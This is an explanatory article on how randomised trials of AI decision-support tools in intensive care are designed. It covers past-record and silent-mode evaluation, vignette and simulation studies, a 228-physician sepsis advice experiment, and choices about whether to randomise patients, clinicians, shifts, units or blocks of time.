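# Randomised trials of AI decision support in intensive care: design, endpoints and pitfalls

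## What is an A/B trial of AI decision support in intensive care?

An A/B trial is a randomised comparison of two conditions, such as a tool switched on versus off, or two versions of the same tool. Software companies popularised the term by testing web pages this way, and some hospitals now run such trials inside their electronic health records. Decision support software gives a clinician a warning, risk estimate or recommendation about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. To test it in intensive care, researchers randomly assign clinicians, patients or units to one of the two conditions and compare the outcomes.

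### Who decides, and on what

An intensive care unit is a hospital ward for people so ill that they need constant monitoring and, often, a machine to support a failing organ. The usual equipment includes ventilators, monitors for heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen, and pumps that deliver drugs and fluids into a vein, according to Britain's NHS. Each nurse looks after one patient, or at most two. Consultants, the senior specialists, lead the medical team and formally review every patient at least twice a day, according to *What is Intensive Care?*, a guide from the UK's Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine. Consultants and unit doctors make the treatment decisions, but the nurse is at the bedside, so the first person to see an alert may not be able to act on it.

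Doctors make decisions far more often than two rounds a day would suggest. In *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue*, Hieber, Schiessl and colleagues (2026) had an observer shadow five physicians on a German surgical unit through 38 twelve-hour shifts and count every clinical decision. The median was 474 per shift, or about one every ninety seconds. Roughly 90% were small, such as stopping a stable medication. Only eight of nearly 18,000 counted as large, a category that would include putting a patient in septic shock on a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. These figures are rough, because the study covered only five doctors on one unit and used a severity score that the researchers devised themselves, but they give a sense of how many other decisions doctors are making when they receive advice from software.

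Intensive care data are plentiful and badly organised. *User experience study to evaluate a clinical decision support system prototype* cites a Canadian estimate of 1,348 data points per critically ill patient per day, and *Requirements for a Bespoke Intensive Care Unit Dashboard* describes the relevant information as scattered across applications, devices and pieces of paper. Kildal (2026), an intensive care doctor, writes in *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* that clinicians can process only a fraction of this information. That is the basic case for decision support, but the scattered data are also a problem for the software, which has to draw on them.

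Sepsis, a frequent target for these tools, is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. In septic shock, the most severe form, blood pressure stays low despite ample fluid, and up to 40% of patients die, according to *Development Process of a Clinical Decision Support System for Empiric Antibiotic Therapies*. Intravenous fluids are mostly salt solutions, given into a vein to increase blood volume and raise blood pressure. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Mechanical ventilation is breathing with the help of a machine, usually through a tube in the windpipe.

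The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) recommends antimicrobials ideally within one hour of recognition when a patient has shock or probable sepsis. For possible sepsis without shock, it suggests a quick investigation first, with treatment within three hours if the concern persists. Fluids come first for low blood pressure, then vasopressors if it stays low. The guideline panel rates the certainty of evidence behind all of these as very low. How much fluid to give and when to switch to vasopressors are even less settled. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of how AI information affects doctors' reasoning about sepsis, describes considerable clinical uncertainty about both.

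### Alerts, recommendations and language models

Researchers test three main kinds of decision support in this setting, and each raises its own problems.

An early-warning system estimates risk from vital signs and health-record data and alerts staff when the risk crosses a threshold. Because the software determines when an alert fires, researchers can log alerts in both arms, display them in only one, and measure from the time of the alert in each. They need to find out whether staff do anything useful after an alert and how many alerts lead to no useful action. They also need to monitor patients who trigger no alert, because staff may take the absence of one as reassurance.

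A treatment recommendation proposes an action, such as giving more fluid or a vasopressor. The clinician usually has a plan already, so the trial has to show whether the advice changes that plan and whether the change is an improvement. Someone has to judge the improvement, and in sepsis there is often no agreed right answer. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) randomised critical care physicians to three formats of advice on written cases and relied on ratings from a panel of sepsis experts. Bad treatment advice is also more directly dangerous than a bad alert. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* reports that early models of this kind were criticised for recommending nonsensical actions and systematically under-treating patients with more severe sepsis.

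A large language model replies in text to whatever a clinician types, so a doctor can enter a case and discuss the diagnosis with it, but a clinician who never opens the program gets nothing from it. Trialists have no single fixed output to test, because the reply depends on the question, the same question can produce different replies, and a supplier may replace the model during the study. Researchers therefore need to fix or record the model version and keep the conversations.

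Much of the intensive care research on language models has so far compared their output with diagnoses or decisions, without randomising clinicians. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and Effectiveness of DeepSeek in Assisting Diagnosis*, looked back at 200 critically ill admissions to see how DeepSeek might help intern physicians diagnose patients. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, also used past cases. Turan, Baydemir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions*, observed current patients and compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the doctors' own decisions. Kidney medicine has a randomised example, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, in which 44 participants worked through written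 cases without AI and 53 with it.

### Why assign by chance

Randomisation means that a chance mechanism, usually a computer-generated list, decides who gets what, and neither staff nor researchers can influence it. Each resulting group is called an arm. The comparison condition is whatever the arm without the new tool receives. This may be ordinary care, an older version of the tool, or the tool running in silent mode, where the software records its output for current patients but doesn't show it to the staff treating them. Any result is relative to this condition, so a sepsis alert, for example, has less room to help on a unit that already screens its patients well.

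Trialists then measure process outcomes, which describe what clinicians did, such as how long they took to give antibiotics, and patient outcomes, which describe what happened to the patient, such as death or days in hospital.

A before-and-after comparison is cheaper than a trial, but it can't separate the effect of the alert from other changes over the same period. A hospital might switch the alert on in March and compare the next six months with the previous six. But infections differ between winter and summer, junior doctors rotate, and a new guideline may have come out in between. Hospitals also tend to buy a tool after a period of poor results, and results often improve after such a period without any intervention.

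The alert can also distort the results by changing who gets diagnosed with sepsis. Suppose doctors on a unit diagnose sepsis in 100 patients, and 30 of them die. With the alert on, they find the same 100 plus 50 milder cases they would have missed, and 5 of those 50 die. Mortality among patients diagnosed with sepsis falls from 30% to 23%, even though the alert has saved nobody.

Randomisation deals with the first group of problems. Both arms run through the same months, so the season and the guideline affect both. Random assignment does not depend on how ill a patient is, so differences in illness between the arms, including unmeasured ones, tend to even out as numbers grow. Statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance alone is likely to leave between the arms. If the difference is larger than that, and the researchers ran the trial properly, the tool is the remaining explanation.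 Comparing doctors who choose to use a tool with doctors who do not lacks this protection, because doctors may well open it for their most puzzling patients.

Even a randomised trial can be biased if researchers count only the patients whom doctors diagnosed with sepsis, because the tool can affect who gets diagnosed. Researchers have to choose which patients to count by a rule that the tool cannot influence, such as counting everyone admitted to the unit.

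### From past records to a live trial

A live trial is expensive and exposes patients to an unproven tool, so developers usually start by running the model on past records and checking whether its output matches what happened to the patients. They usually measure this with the AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the predicted event than to one who did not. A perfect model scores 1.0, and random guessing scores 0.5.

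Even a high score on past records doesn't show how clinicians will respond to a model's output, because no clinician in those records saw it. Suppose that a model would have flagged a patient at two o'clock, three hours before the recorded diagnosis of sepsis. The flag would not have led to earlier treatment if the doctor had already suspected sepsis and started antibiotics at half past one. The doctor might also have disbelieved the flag or been busy with another patient. de Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* that the value of sepsis models that outperform the standard clinical scores depends on whether earlier predictions lead to timely treatment and better decisions. Records are even less informative about treatment recommendations, since they show how each patient fared under the treatment given but not under the alternative.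 *AI as an intervention* recommends statistical methods for estimating outcomes under the alternative, as a way to choose between models before a trial.

Silent mode comes next. It tests only whether the model still works on today's patients, with data arriving as they do in practice. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, had built a model to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for an obstruction. Its AUC was 0.90 on past records but fell to 0.50 on 523 kidneys in silent mode, where the model classed every kidney as obstructed. The team first suspected that the drop occurred because the new patients were younger and differed in which kidney was affected, but adjusting for age and side hardly helped. The main cause turned out to be the image file format. Once the team saved the new images in the old format, the AUC rose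 to 0.85, and a retrained model reached about 0.91 on a second silent run. This model was tested in a urology clinic, but intensive care models typically draw on many more data feeds, any of which can change format.

Studies using written cases, or vignettes, involve the clinician, whom silent mode leaves out. Each participant reads a patient's case, with or without the tool's advice, and makes a decision. Researchers learn whether the advice changes decisions when nothing else is competing for attention, and they can include wrong advice without endangering anyone. A simulated ward adds alarms, colleagues and time pressure, so it tests whether people can use the tool while doing the rest of the job. Kildal describes plans to study extubation, the removal of a breathing tube, partly through simulation with and without AI. Doctors who extubate too early may have to put the tube back, and those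 who wait too long expose the patient to avoidable complications.

Only a live trial can show whether care changes on a working unit and whether patients do better for it.

The order of the middle steps is fairly flexible. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* and *Artificial Intelligence for Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prevention in Cardiac Surgery* both place silent mode before any testing with clinicians, and a randomised trial after it. But a team could reasonably run written cases with clinicians first, since these need no live data. There is also no standard way to run silent mode. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* describes inconsistent terms and reporting, and a lack of formal guidance.

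### How many tools have got that far

Very few published studies of AI for intensive care test a model at the bedside. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) is a systematic review of 1,263 studies of AI for adult intensive care published between July 2020 and June 2024. The reviewers graded each study on a nine-level readiness scale adapted from NASA. Of these studies, 936 (74%) had got no further than building a model, 302 (24%) had tested one on data from a new setting, and 25 (2%) had put one into a clinical environment. Of those 25, five ran the model silently, five examined whether it fitted the workflow, and 15 evaluated its effectiveness. None had reached the top level, integration into routine practice.

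The tools that reached later-stage studies differ from the ones researchers prefer to build. A third of the earlier-stage studies predicted mortality, but none of the 25 later-stage studies did, and 13 of the 25 analysed videos or images. No study had put a language model into the clinical workflow, though this finding is dated because the search stopped in June 2024 and language models have changed greatly since. The reviewers also excluded tools designed for the whole hospital, some of which have had large trials. Across all of medicine, Kildal cites only 86 published randomised evaluations of machine learning in real clinical settings up to 2024.

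Freyer, Buch and colleagues (2026), in *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, counted 36 AI devices authorised for intensive care as of July 2025. Of these, 21 were available only in the United States, 9 only in the European Union and 6 in both. The most common function was prediction, with 13 devices. The 36 also include portable MRI scanners, ultrasound machines and two platforms for running other software, so fewer than 36 would count as decision support.

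Products can exist without published bedside studies behind them, so Freyer and colleagues' count is compatible with the view that little has moved from research into practice, although they present it as a challenge to that view. Of the 27 devices on the American market, 24 came through a route in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and regulators do not generally require a peer-reviewed publication. Freyer and colleagues warn against taking authorisation as proof that patients benefit. Their count omits software that hospitals build for their own use, which needs no authorisation in either market, so the number of tools running on units may be well above 36.

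## How can a tool be tested on clinicians before it reaches patients?

A randomised vignette study, in which chance decides what advice clinicians see on each written case, is usually cheaper than a simulated ward.

### Building a vignette study

Researchers first choose the cases, often from the records of real patients so that the vital signs and laboratory results fit together, and run the model on each record to get the advice it would have given. The choice of patients largely determines what the study can find. If the tool agrees with ordinary practice in every case, its advice cannot change any decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an experiment with a model that suggests doses of fluid and vasopressor in sepsis, researchers chose twelve of the 24 cases by whether the model's two doses resembled those the patients'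 own doctors had given. This guarantees some disagreement, though perhaps more than clinicians would meet on a ward. Using a large pool of cases also makes the result depend less on any one patient. In *Impact of a Cellular Host-Response Sepsis Diagnostic on Clinical Decision Making*, a study of a new laboratory test, each clinician received ten cases drawn at random from 100.

Researchers then need a reference standard, the judgement or fact against which they score each decision. A later test result may serve for a diagnosis, but for a treatment in sepsis they usually ask a panel of experts to rate the options. The panel should finish before the first participant starts and should not see the tool's advice, which could influence its ratings.

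Participants also need some information about the tool, and this affects how far they trust it. Clinicians in the laboratory test study attended a 45-minute session and watched a 23-minute video that covered the test's accuracy. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, told physicians that an AI system had done well on past records but that nobody had yet evaluated it prospectively. Clinicians may rely on a tool more if their hospital introduces it more enthusiastically than that.

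Researchers can then randomise two things separately. They can randomly assign each clinician to one version of the advice, such as a single recommendation or a list of options, which the clinician keeps throughout. They can also randomise which cases come with advice. A computer makes a new draw for each clinician, so every case appears sometimes with advice and sometimes without. If the hard cases always came with advice and the easy ones never did, a helpful tool could look harmful.

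Clinicians get quicker with practice and may tire towards the end, so researchers usually shuffle the order of the cases as well. Sometimes they fix part of the order. Festor and colleagues gave every physician safe advice on the first patient, to build some trust before any dangerous advice appeared, and varied the order after that.

Researchers also have to choose when to record the decision. If clinicians answer only once, after seeing the advice, the comparison is with answers from cases without advice. If they answer before and after, researchers can measure how far the advice moved each person. Festor and colleagues used this formula:

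influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (advised dose − first dose)

A doctor who first plans 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 200 and settles on 150 scores 0.5. A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. The score is undefined when the first plan already matches the advice, because the formula's denominator is then zero.

Asking doctors for their plan twice also changes the situation under study. A doctor who has committed to a plan may stick to it to stay consistent, or may revise it only because they were asked again. At the bedside, a recommendation may appear before the doctor has formed any plan, and a study that always collects a plan first can't measure how doctors respond in that case.

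### Parallel and crossover designs

In a parallel design, each clinician works in only one arm, for example with the tool or without it. In a crossover design, each clinician works in both arms, and researchers compare that person's decisions under the two conditions. Clinicians differ a great deal in skill and habit, and a crossover needs fewer of them because it removes those differences from the comparison. Researchers can also randomise case by case, as in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, where physicians interviewed virtual patients by voice.

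Clinicians remember a case they have just seen, so a crossover study that uses vignettes needs two sets of cases, and researchers have to vary which set is paired with the tool.

Learning can bias the result if every clinician works in the same order. Suppose clinicians choose well in 50% of cases in the first half of a session and, purely through practice, in 60% in the second half. If they all work unaided first and with the tool second, a useless tool appears to add ten percentage points. If half of them start with the tool instead, each condition averages 55% and the false benefit disappears.

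Carry-over, where the effect of one condition lasts into the next, is harder to deal with. For example, a tool's advice may teach a doctor to start vasopressors earlier, and the doctor may go on doing so with the tool off. If the practice effect is the same as in the last example, the tool adds ten points, and clinicians who start with it keep the whole gain afterwards, then their unaided score in the second half is 70%. Clinicians who start unaided score 50% in the first half, so unaided decisions average 60%. Decisions with the tool score 60% in the first half and 70% in the second, an average of 65%. The researchers would therefore measure a benefit of five points instead of ten. In drug trials they can leave a gap between conditions while the first drug leaves the body, but a gap does much less to remove what a doctor has learned.

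A parallel design avoids carry-over between arms but needs more participants. It is the safer choice when users are likely to learn something from the tool.

### A sepsis model on past records

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, by Venkatesh Sivaraman and colleagues (October 2026), evaluates a model on past records and tests the same model in a vignette experiment.

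For a patient in a given four-hour period, the model finds the 100 most similar patient-periods in MIMIC-IV, a large American database of intensive care records. It groups them by treatment and calculates what share of each group died in hospital. There are twelve possible treatments, which combine four choices about fluid (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a diuretic to remove fluid) with three about vasopressors (none, one or several). The model recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate.

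This method can mislead, since doctors tend to give less treatment to patients who look better. A treatment can therefore have a low death rate because the patients who received it were less sick. The team reduced the problem by matching patients on the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, but doctors at the bedside also see things the score doesn't measure.

The team compared the model with doctors using 6,928 patients whose records were not used to train it. They used weighted importance sampling, which gives most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the model would have recommended. For each four-hour period, the researchers divide the probability that the model would choose the treatment actually given by the probability that doctors would choose it, then multiply these ratios over the stay. If doctors would choose a treatment half the time and the model almost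 always, the ratio is about 2, and three such periods in a row give a weight of about 8. A single period in which the doctor did something else sharply reduces the weight. The outcome score is mainly 15 points for leaving hospital alive or minus 15 for dying, with small adjustments as organ failure improved or worsened.

On this scale, the model's policy was 2.97 points better than the doctors'. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.22 to 4.61. The model's advice was also fairly conventional, matching the original doctors in 67.6% of decisions about fluid and 90.5% of those about vasopressors.

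The model's advantage disappeared in some types of complex case. The team defined complexity in four ways. Among patients who often had abnormal results in at least five groups of tests, such as kidney and liver function, the model scored 2.98 points below the doctors. Among patients for whom it found widely different treatments plausible, it scored 1.43 points below. Both shortfalls could be due to chance, but in both groups the model performed significantly worse, relative to the doctors, than it did in the remaining patients. There was a similar but non-significant drop among patients with a large number of plausible treatments. Severity of illness alone made little difference. Among patients with high SOFA scores, the model's estimated advantage was 2.37 points, close to the overall figure, though the interval included zero.

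All these estimates are somewhat fragile. Patients had an average of 30 four-hour periods each, and few doctors will have matched the model through a long stay. The team had to cap the largest weights to stop a handful of patients from dominating the result. Still, the drop in complex cases is a reason not to rely on an overall average, because clinicians in the group's earlier interviews had said they wanted help with complex cases in particular.

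### 228 physicians and six hard cases

The experiment tested whether the model could help doctors at all in cases where its advice was unreliable. The researchers registered their plan in advance and wrote six vignettes based on real patients. One describes a previously healthy 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection. Her blood pressure is 71/53 after a litre of fluid, her blood results are not back, and faint crackles in her lungs may mean that fluid is collecting there. More fluid might raise her blood pressure or make her breathing worse.

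For each case, physicians chose a plan for the next four hours from 14 to 16 options. These were the model's twelve treatments plus a few conditional plans, such as giving some fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient did not respond. Five critical care physicians with 15 to 22 years' experience had already rated every option from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the model's output. Their ratings differed by more than three points on 28 of the 88 options, and they discussed these until they reached a consensus. For the rest, the team used the median rating.

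A decision counted as optimal if no other option for that case had a higher rating. This is a relative standard, since in at least one case the best option scored only 5.

A computer assigned each participant to one of three advice formats: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Earlier research had suggested that less prescriptive advice would make physicians think for themselves. Each participant worked through four randomly chosen cases and could do two more. They received no advice on one randomly selected case.

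The design is parallel for the comparison between formats but closer to a crossover for the comparison with unaided decisions, because no arm worked without the tool throughout. Most physicians had probably seen some of the model's advice before they reached their unaided case, so anything they had learned from it could have carried over to that case.

Of the 247 physicians who took part in late 2025, 228 gave complete responses. Without advice, they chose an optimal treatment in 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%). Their choices varied widely, with an average of 7.7 different treatments per case.

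| What the physician saw | Optimal decisions | Estimate if physicians had always followed the advice | Odds ratio against unaided decisions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – | – |
| Single recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% | 1.69 (1.10 to 2.58) |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | 1.08 (0.72 to 1.63) |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0.81 (0.54 to 1.22) |

No format differed significantly from unaided decisions, though the single recommendation came closest. Its interval excludes an odds ratio of 1 (no difference), but after the team corrected for multiple comparisons, the p-value was 0.077, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A benefit of that size may well be real, but this experiment does not establish it.

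Physicians who saw a single recommendation made better decisions than those who saw options to avoid (p = 0.002). This result is less firm than it looks, because the registered plan was to analyse the full seven-point ratings, and that analysis gave a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). The team says it switched to the share of optimal decisions because that is easier to interpret.

Physicians who saw the single recommendation chose well in 56.3% of decisions, whereas following it every time would have given 31.8%. Their choices differed from those of unaided physicians, so they had not simply ignored it. To see how they used it, the team placed the treatments on a grid, with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other, and sorted decisions into those that matched the recommendation, those one step away (neighbouring plans), and the rest. When the recommendation was good, 21.3%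 of physicians chose a neighbouring plan, compared with 48.7% without advice. When it was poor, 38.8% did, compared with 25.5% without advice, although that rise on its own could be chance (p = 0.09). With poor advice, neighbouring plans were also far more likely to be optimal than more distant ones.

Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". On their account, a doctor who disagrees with a recommendation looks at the patient again and then moves part of the way towards it. Physicians tended to accept the advice on fluid and change the advice on vasopressors. For the woman with the kidney infection, the share of physicians choosing a conditional vasopressor plan was 24 percentage points higher with the recommendation than without it. The model could not have suggested that plan, because none of its twelve treatments was conditional.

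The group had found something similar in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), in which 24 intensive care clinicians talked through four simulated cases while using an AI tool. Most of them accepted parts of a recommendation and rejected other parts. The researchers had expected them either to accept the advice or to ignore it, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Assistance of AI in the decision-making process of clinicians in intensive care* (2023).

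The evidence that adaptation improves decisions is weaker. The team devised this analysis after collecting the data, and it depends on six cases with one recommendation each. When the advice was poor, the best treatment often happened to be one step away from it, so physicians who moved towards the advice also moved towards the best treatment. If the advice had been further from the best treatment, moving towards it could have made decisions worse. Physicians also relied on the advice without adapting it. They chose the exact recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions with advice, compared with 8.0% without it, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

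Physicians' comments give some support to the idea of a second look, but only seven wrote that the advice had made them think harder or re-evaluate the patient. Five of those seven had seen the single recommendation. Lists of options seem to have been more of a distraction. One physician found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence", and 23 of those who saw options to avoid said they would rather know what to do.

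### Judging a plan without knowing who wrote it

Clinicians can also judge a tool's plans instead of using them. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) is a University of Pennsylvania protocol for a "Clinician Turing Test", named after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a person can tell a machine from a human. The test evaluates AVA, the AI ventilator assistant, which recommends treatment for ventilated patients with sepsis and acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure.

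The researchers aim to recruit 350 critical care clinicians from six American hospitals and show each of them nine written cases, each with a treatment plan. For each case, the researchers randomly select either AVA's plan or the treatment that the patient's own clinicians gave, with equal probability. Participants say which source they think the plan came from and how safe and appropriate they find it.

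Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. An ordinary statistical test can't establish that clinicians are guessing, because a small study may miss a real ability to tell the plans apart. The researchers therefore plan an equivalence test, which requires a margin around 50% and data precise enough to rule out any accuracy outside it. With a margin of ten points, for example, an estimate of 52% would pass if its interval ran from 48% to 56%, but not if it ran from 40% to 64%.

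The team expected results in 2026, but none had appeared by early December. The registry entry, last updated in February 2026 and reproduced on the website Syfrah, gives a start date of 5 December 2025 and a planned completion date of 1 May 2026. It also lists eight cases per clinician, four from each source, but the protocol specifies nine.

The same research centre has finished a related study in primary care, *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (Streiffer, Press and colleagues, 2026). Ten clinicians reviewed 799 past visits. For each visit they saw a list of diagnoses and orders, such as blood tests, from one of two models or from the clinician who had seen the patient. Without knowing the source, they marked the items they disagreed with and added any that were missing.

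The researchers decided in advance to count two sources as equivalent if they differed by less than one disagreement per visit. Both models met that standard for diagnoses but not for orders, where reviewers disagreed with the general model about 1.3 more times per visit than with the clinicians. The models also listed more orders, which gave reviewers more to disagree with, but the researchers could not establish equivalence for the proportion of disagreements either. They note that the study measured agreement with clinical judgement, not accuracy.

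When clinicians don't know whether a plan came from AVA or a human, neither distrust of AI nor enthusiasm for it can bias their ratings. If they rated AVA's plans as less safe than human ones, its developers would learn this before any patient was exposed to the tool.

A pass would mean less, because the comparison is with what the patients' own clinicians did, which may not have been the best treatment. A model could pass by copying ordinary practice, including its mistakes, or might fail because it found better treatments that looked unusual. An average accuracy near 50% could also hide a few dangerous plans.

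The result of such a test depends largely on who judges the tool's output. In *The detectability paradox*, medical experts correctly guessed about 60% of the time whether a person or a machine had written a medical report. Software was right about 98% of the time, so the reports differed in ways the experts mostly missed. Readers can also miss plausible errors. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, describes participants who could not tell AI answers from doctors' answers and rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers.

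Nobody in a study of this kind uses the tool to make a decision. A clinician may approve of a finished plan that wouldn't have changed their own decision, so the Pennsylvania study can't replace an experiment like Sivaraman's.

### What a simulated ward adds

In Festor and colleagues' study, 38 physicians each assessed six patients with sepsis in a mock intensive care room at Imperial College London. They could examine a mannequin, watch a monitor, and read a handover note and a paper chart. A member of the research team played the nurse and gave scripted answers. Physicians prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour, saw a recommendation on a screen, and prescribed again.

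The team had invented the six recommendations and made two of them dangerous. Most physicians rejected the dangerous ones. The companion paper *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports that local doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

Physicians in such a room have to find information that a vignette would summarise for them, so researchers can study where they look. Festor and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses for this, but obtained usable data from only 19 of the 38 physicians. Physicians could also ask for a senior opinion. For one patient per physician, the nurse tried up to three times to persuade the physician to accept dangerous advice.

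A simulation can also include real colleagues. In *Human-AI teaming*, 180 intensive care doctors and nurses at a Swiss hospital, in 45 teams of four, treated a mannequin with the help of an AI agent, with everyone in their usual role.

This setup limits the number of participants, since everyone has to come to the room, and it still leaves out much of real clinical work. The physicians in Festor and colleagues' study faced no time pressure or competing priorities. Intensive care doctors typically set a target, such as a blood pressure, and leave the nurse to adjust the dose, but in the study they had to name the dose themselves. They could not change sedation or antibiotics. They also made only one treatment decision per patient, so they could not adjust the plan based on how the patient responded.

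### Do the results carry over to the bedside?

There is a reasonable argument that results from these simulated cases carry over to practice. The participants are practising clinicians, the cases often come from real patients, and the decisions resemble those they make at work. Any artificial feature of the study is present in every arm. If physicians take less care over a patient on paper, they presumably do so with and without advice, so the difference between arms may be right even if each rate is wrong. On this view, 47.1% is not a reliable estimate of how often American specialists treat sepsis well, but the 13-point gap between the best and worst formats might also occur in practice.

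The gap is reliable only if the missing conditions affect the formats equally, and time pressure may not. Physicians in the vignette experiment took a median of 106 seconds per case, with no other patient to attend to. The doctors whom Hieber and colleagues shadowed made a decision roughly every 90 seconds for twelve hours. Adapting a recommendation takes thought, and a busy doctor might accept it unchanged. Doing so in these six cases would have cut the rate of optimal decisions to about 32%, well below what physicians achieved unaided.

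A bedside doctor also has information that a vignette lacks. In their comments, 22 physicians said that details such as a bedside assessment would help them decide. A doctor who can examine the patient may spot bad advice sooner, so it isn't clear whether vignettes overestimate or underestimate the effect of a tool's advice at the bedside.

The lack of consequences is equally hard to interpret. A wrong answer on paper harms nobody, which may make physicians careless or bolder than usual, but they also know that researchers will score them. One participant wrote that the advice itself felt like "someone else was watching over me". The participants were also volunteers. Of the 1,691 physicians on the recruitment lists, 247 took part, most of them from university hospitals.

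Short studies cannot reproduce the effects of months of use. Over that time, doctors have less reason to check a tool that has been right about hundreds of patients, and they may stop reading one that is often wrong. The median participant spent only 18 minutes on the vignette experiment. In the Imperial simulation, a third of the recommendations were dangerous, which would make participants more cautious.

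None of these studies compared clinicians' choices on written or simulated cases with their decisions about real patients, so they don't show how well one predicts the other.

How much a vignette study can show also depends on the kind of tool. A treatment recommendation that does not help doctors who have time and quiet is unlikely to help them on a busy night, so a poor result with vignettes is a good reason to redesign the tool before a live trial. This reasoning does not apply to an early-warning alert, which is useful mainly because it draws attention to a patient nobody is looking at. A vignette puts that patient in front of the doctor from the start, so an alert could make no difference in a vignette study and still help on a ward. It could also do unexpected harm there. Festor and colleagues cite a kidney-injury alert that performed well on past records but worsened outcomes once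 it was in use.

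## Who or what should be randomised on a live unit?

On a live unit, several people treat the same patient and each of them treats several patients, whereas in a vignette study each clinician works alone on a hypothetical patient. Researchers can assign the tool to patients, clinicians, shifts, units, hospitals or blocks of time. Their choice affects what the result means and how many patients the trial needs.

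### Patients, clinicians and shifts

Randomising individual patients is usually cheapest. The health record system assigns each new patient to one of two arms, and staff see the tool's output for only one arm. Because each patient is randomised separately, differences in illness between the arms even out quickly. The trial then estimates the effect of showing the tool for one patient while the same staff see it for others, but a hospital deciding whether to install the tool wants to know how care would change if staff had it for everyone.

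The gap between those two quantities depends on what staff learn from the tool. A risk score calculated from one patient's blood results gives a nurse little information about the patient in the next bed. A reminder to measure lactate whenever blood pressure is low gives the nurse a rule to use on every patient, including those in the comparison arm. Patient-level assignment therefore suits the risk score much better than the reminder. On a busy unit, an alert that draws a doctor to one patient may also make a patient in the comparison arm wait longer, which would make the tool look better than it is.

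Randomising clinicians tests the effect of giving a particular doctor or nurse the tool. It works best where one person is responsible for a patient's care, as in an emergency department. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) randomised 66 emergency physicians in San Diego. Some received feedback from a language model that checked at patient discharge whether the doctor had met an American standard for sepsis care. They met it for 82.9% of patients, compared with 70.1% in the other arm. But the feedback arm included 180 patients and the comparison arm only 121. A physician who rated the study for the review service KT+ pointed out that the doctors knew their assignment, which could have influenced which patients they took. Differences in the shifts they worked might also explain the imbalance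 in patient numbers.

Randomising clinicians is a poor choice if the outcome is survival, because several clinicians care for each intensive care patient. The consultant may have the tool while the night doctor does not, and the nurse changes with the shift, so it is unclear which arm the patient belongs to. Randomising clinicians can still work for a decision that one identifiable person makes, such as writing a ventilator order.

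Randomising by shift puts everyone on duty in the same arm, so staff don't treat patients from both arms at the same time. Researchers can then estimate how the tool changes what staff do during a shift, provided they randomise day and night shifts separately, because staffing differs. But a patient who spends five days on a unit with twelve-hour shifts passes through ten shifts, about five of them with the tool on. Nearly every patient gets a similar mixture, so there is no group treated without the tool in which to compare deaths. Staff also pass on what they learned from an alert to the next shift, even when that shift has the tool off.

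### Units, hospitals and blocks of time

With cluster randomisation, everyone on a unit is in the same arm. The result is closer to what a hospital wants to know, because it includes whatever staff learn from one patient and apply to another. However, the trial must be larger, since patients on one unit tend to resemble each other and each adds less information than an independently assigned patient would. Units also differ from each other. A hospital may have one unit for heart surgery and one for general medicine, and researchers would learn very little about the tool by randomly assigning one unit to each arm. Doctors who rotate between units and patients who transfer blur the comparison further.

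Randomising whole hospitals is the most effective way to separate staff who have the tool from staff who don't, but each hospital has to agree to take part and connect the software to its own records, so trials tend to include few hospitals. If researchers randomly give a tool to two of four hospitals, there are only six possible pairs, so even a useless tool has a one in six chance of going to the two that end up with the lowest death rates.

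A single unit can act as its own comparison if researchers randomise blocks of time, such as weeks with the tool on or off. Some teams alternate the blocks instead of randomising them. *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019) describes callers at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, who phoned patients about annual check-ups. They found it confusing to change scripts between calls, so they changed weekly. Strict alternation is predictable, which matters more when staff can bring forward or delay an admission.

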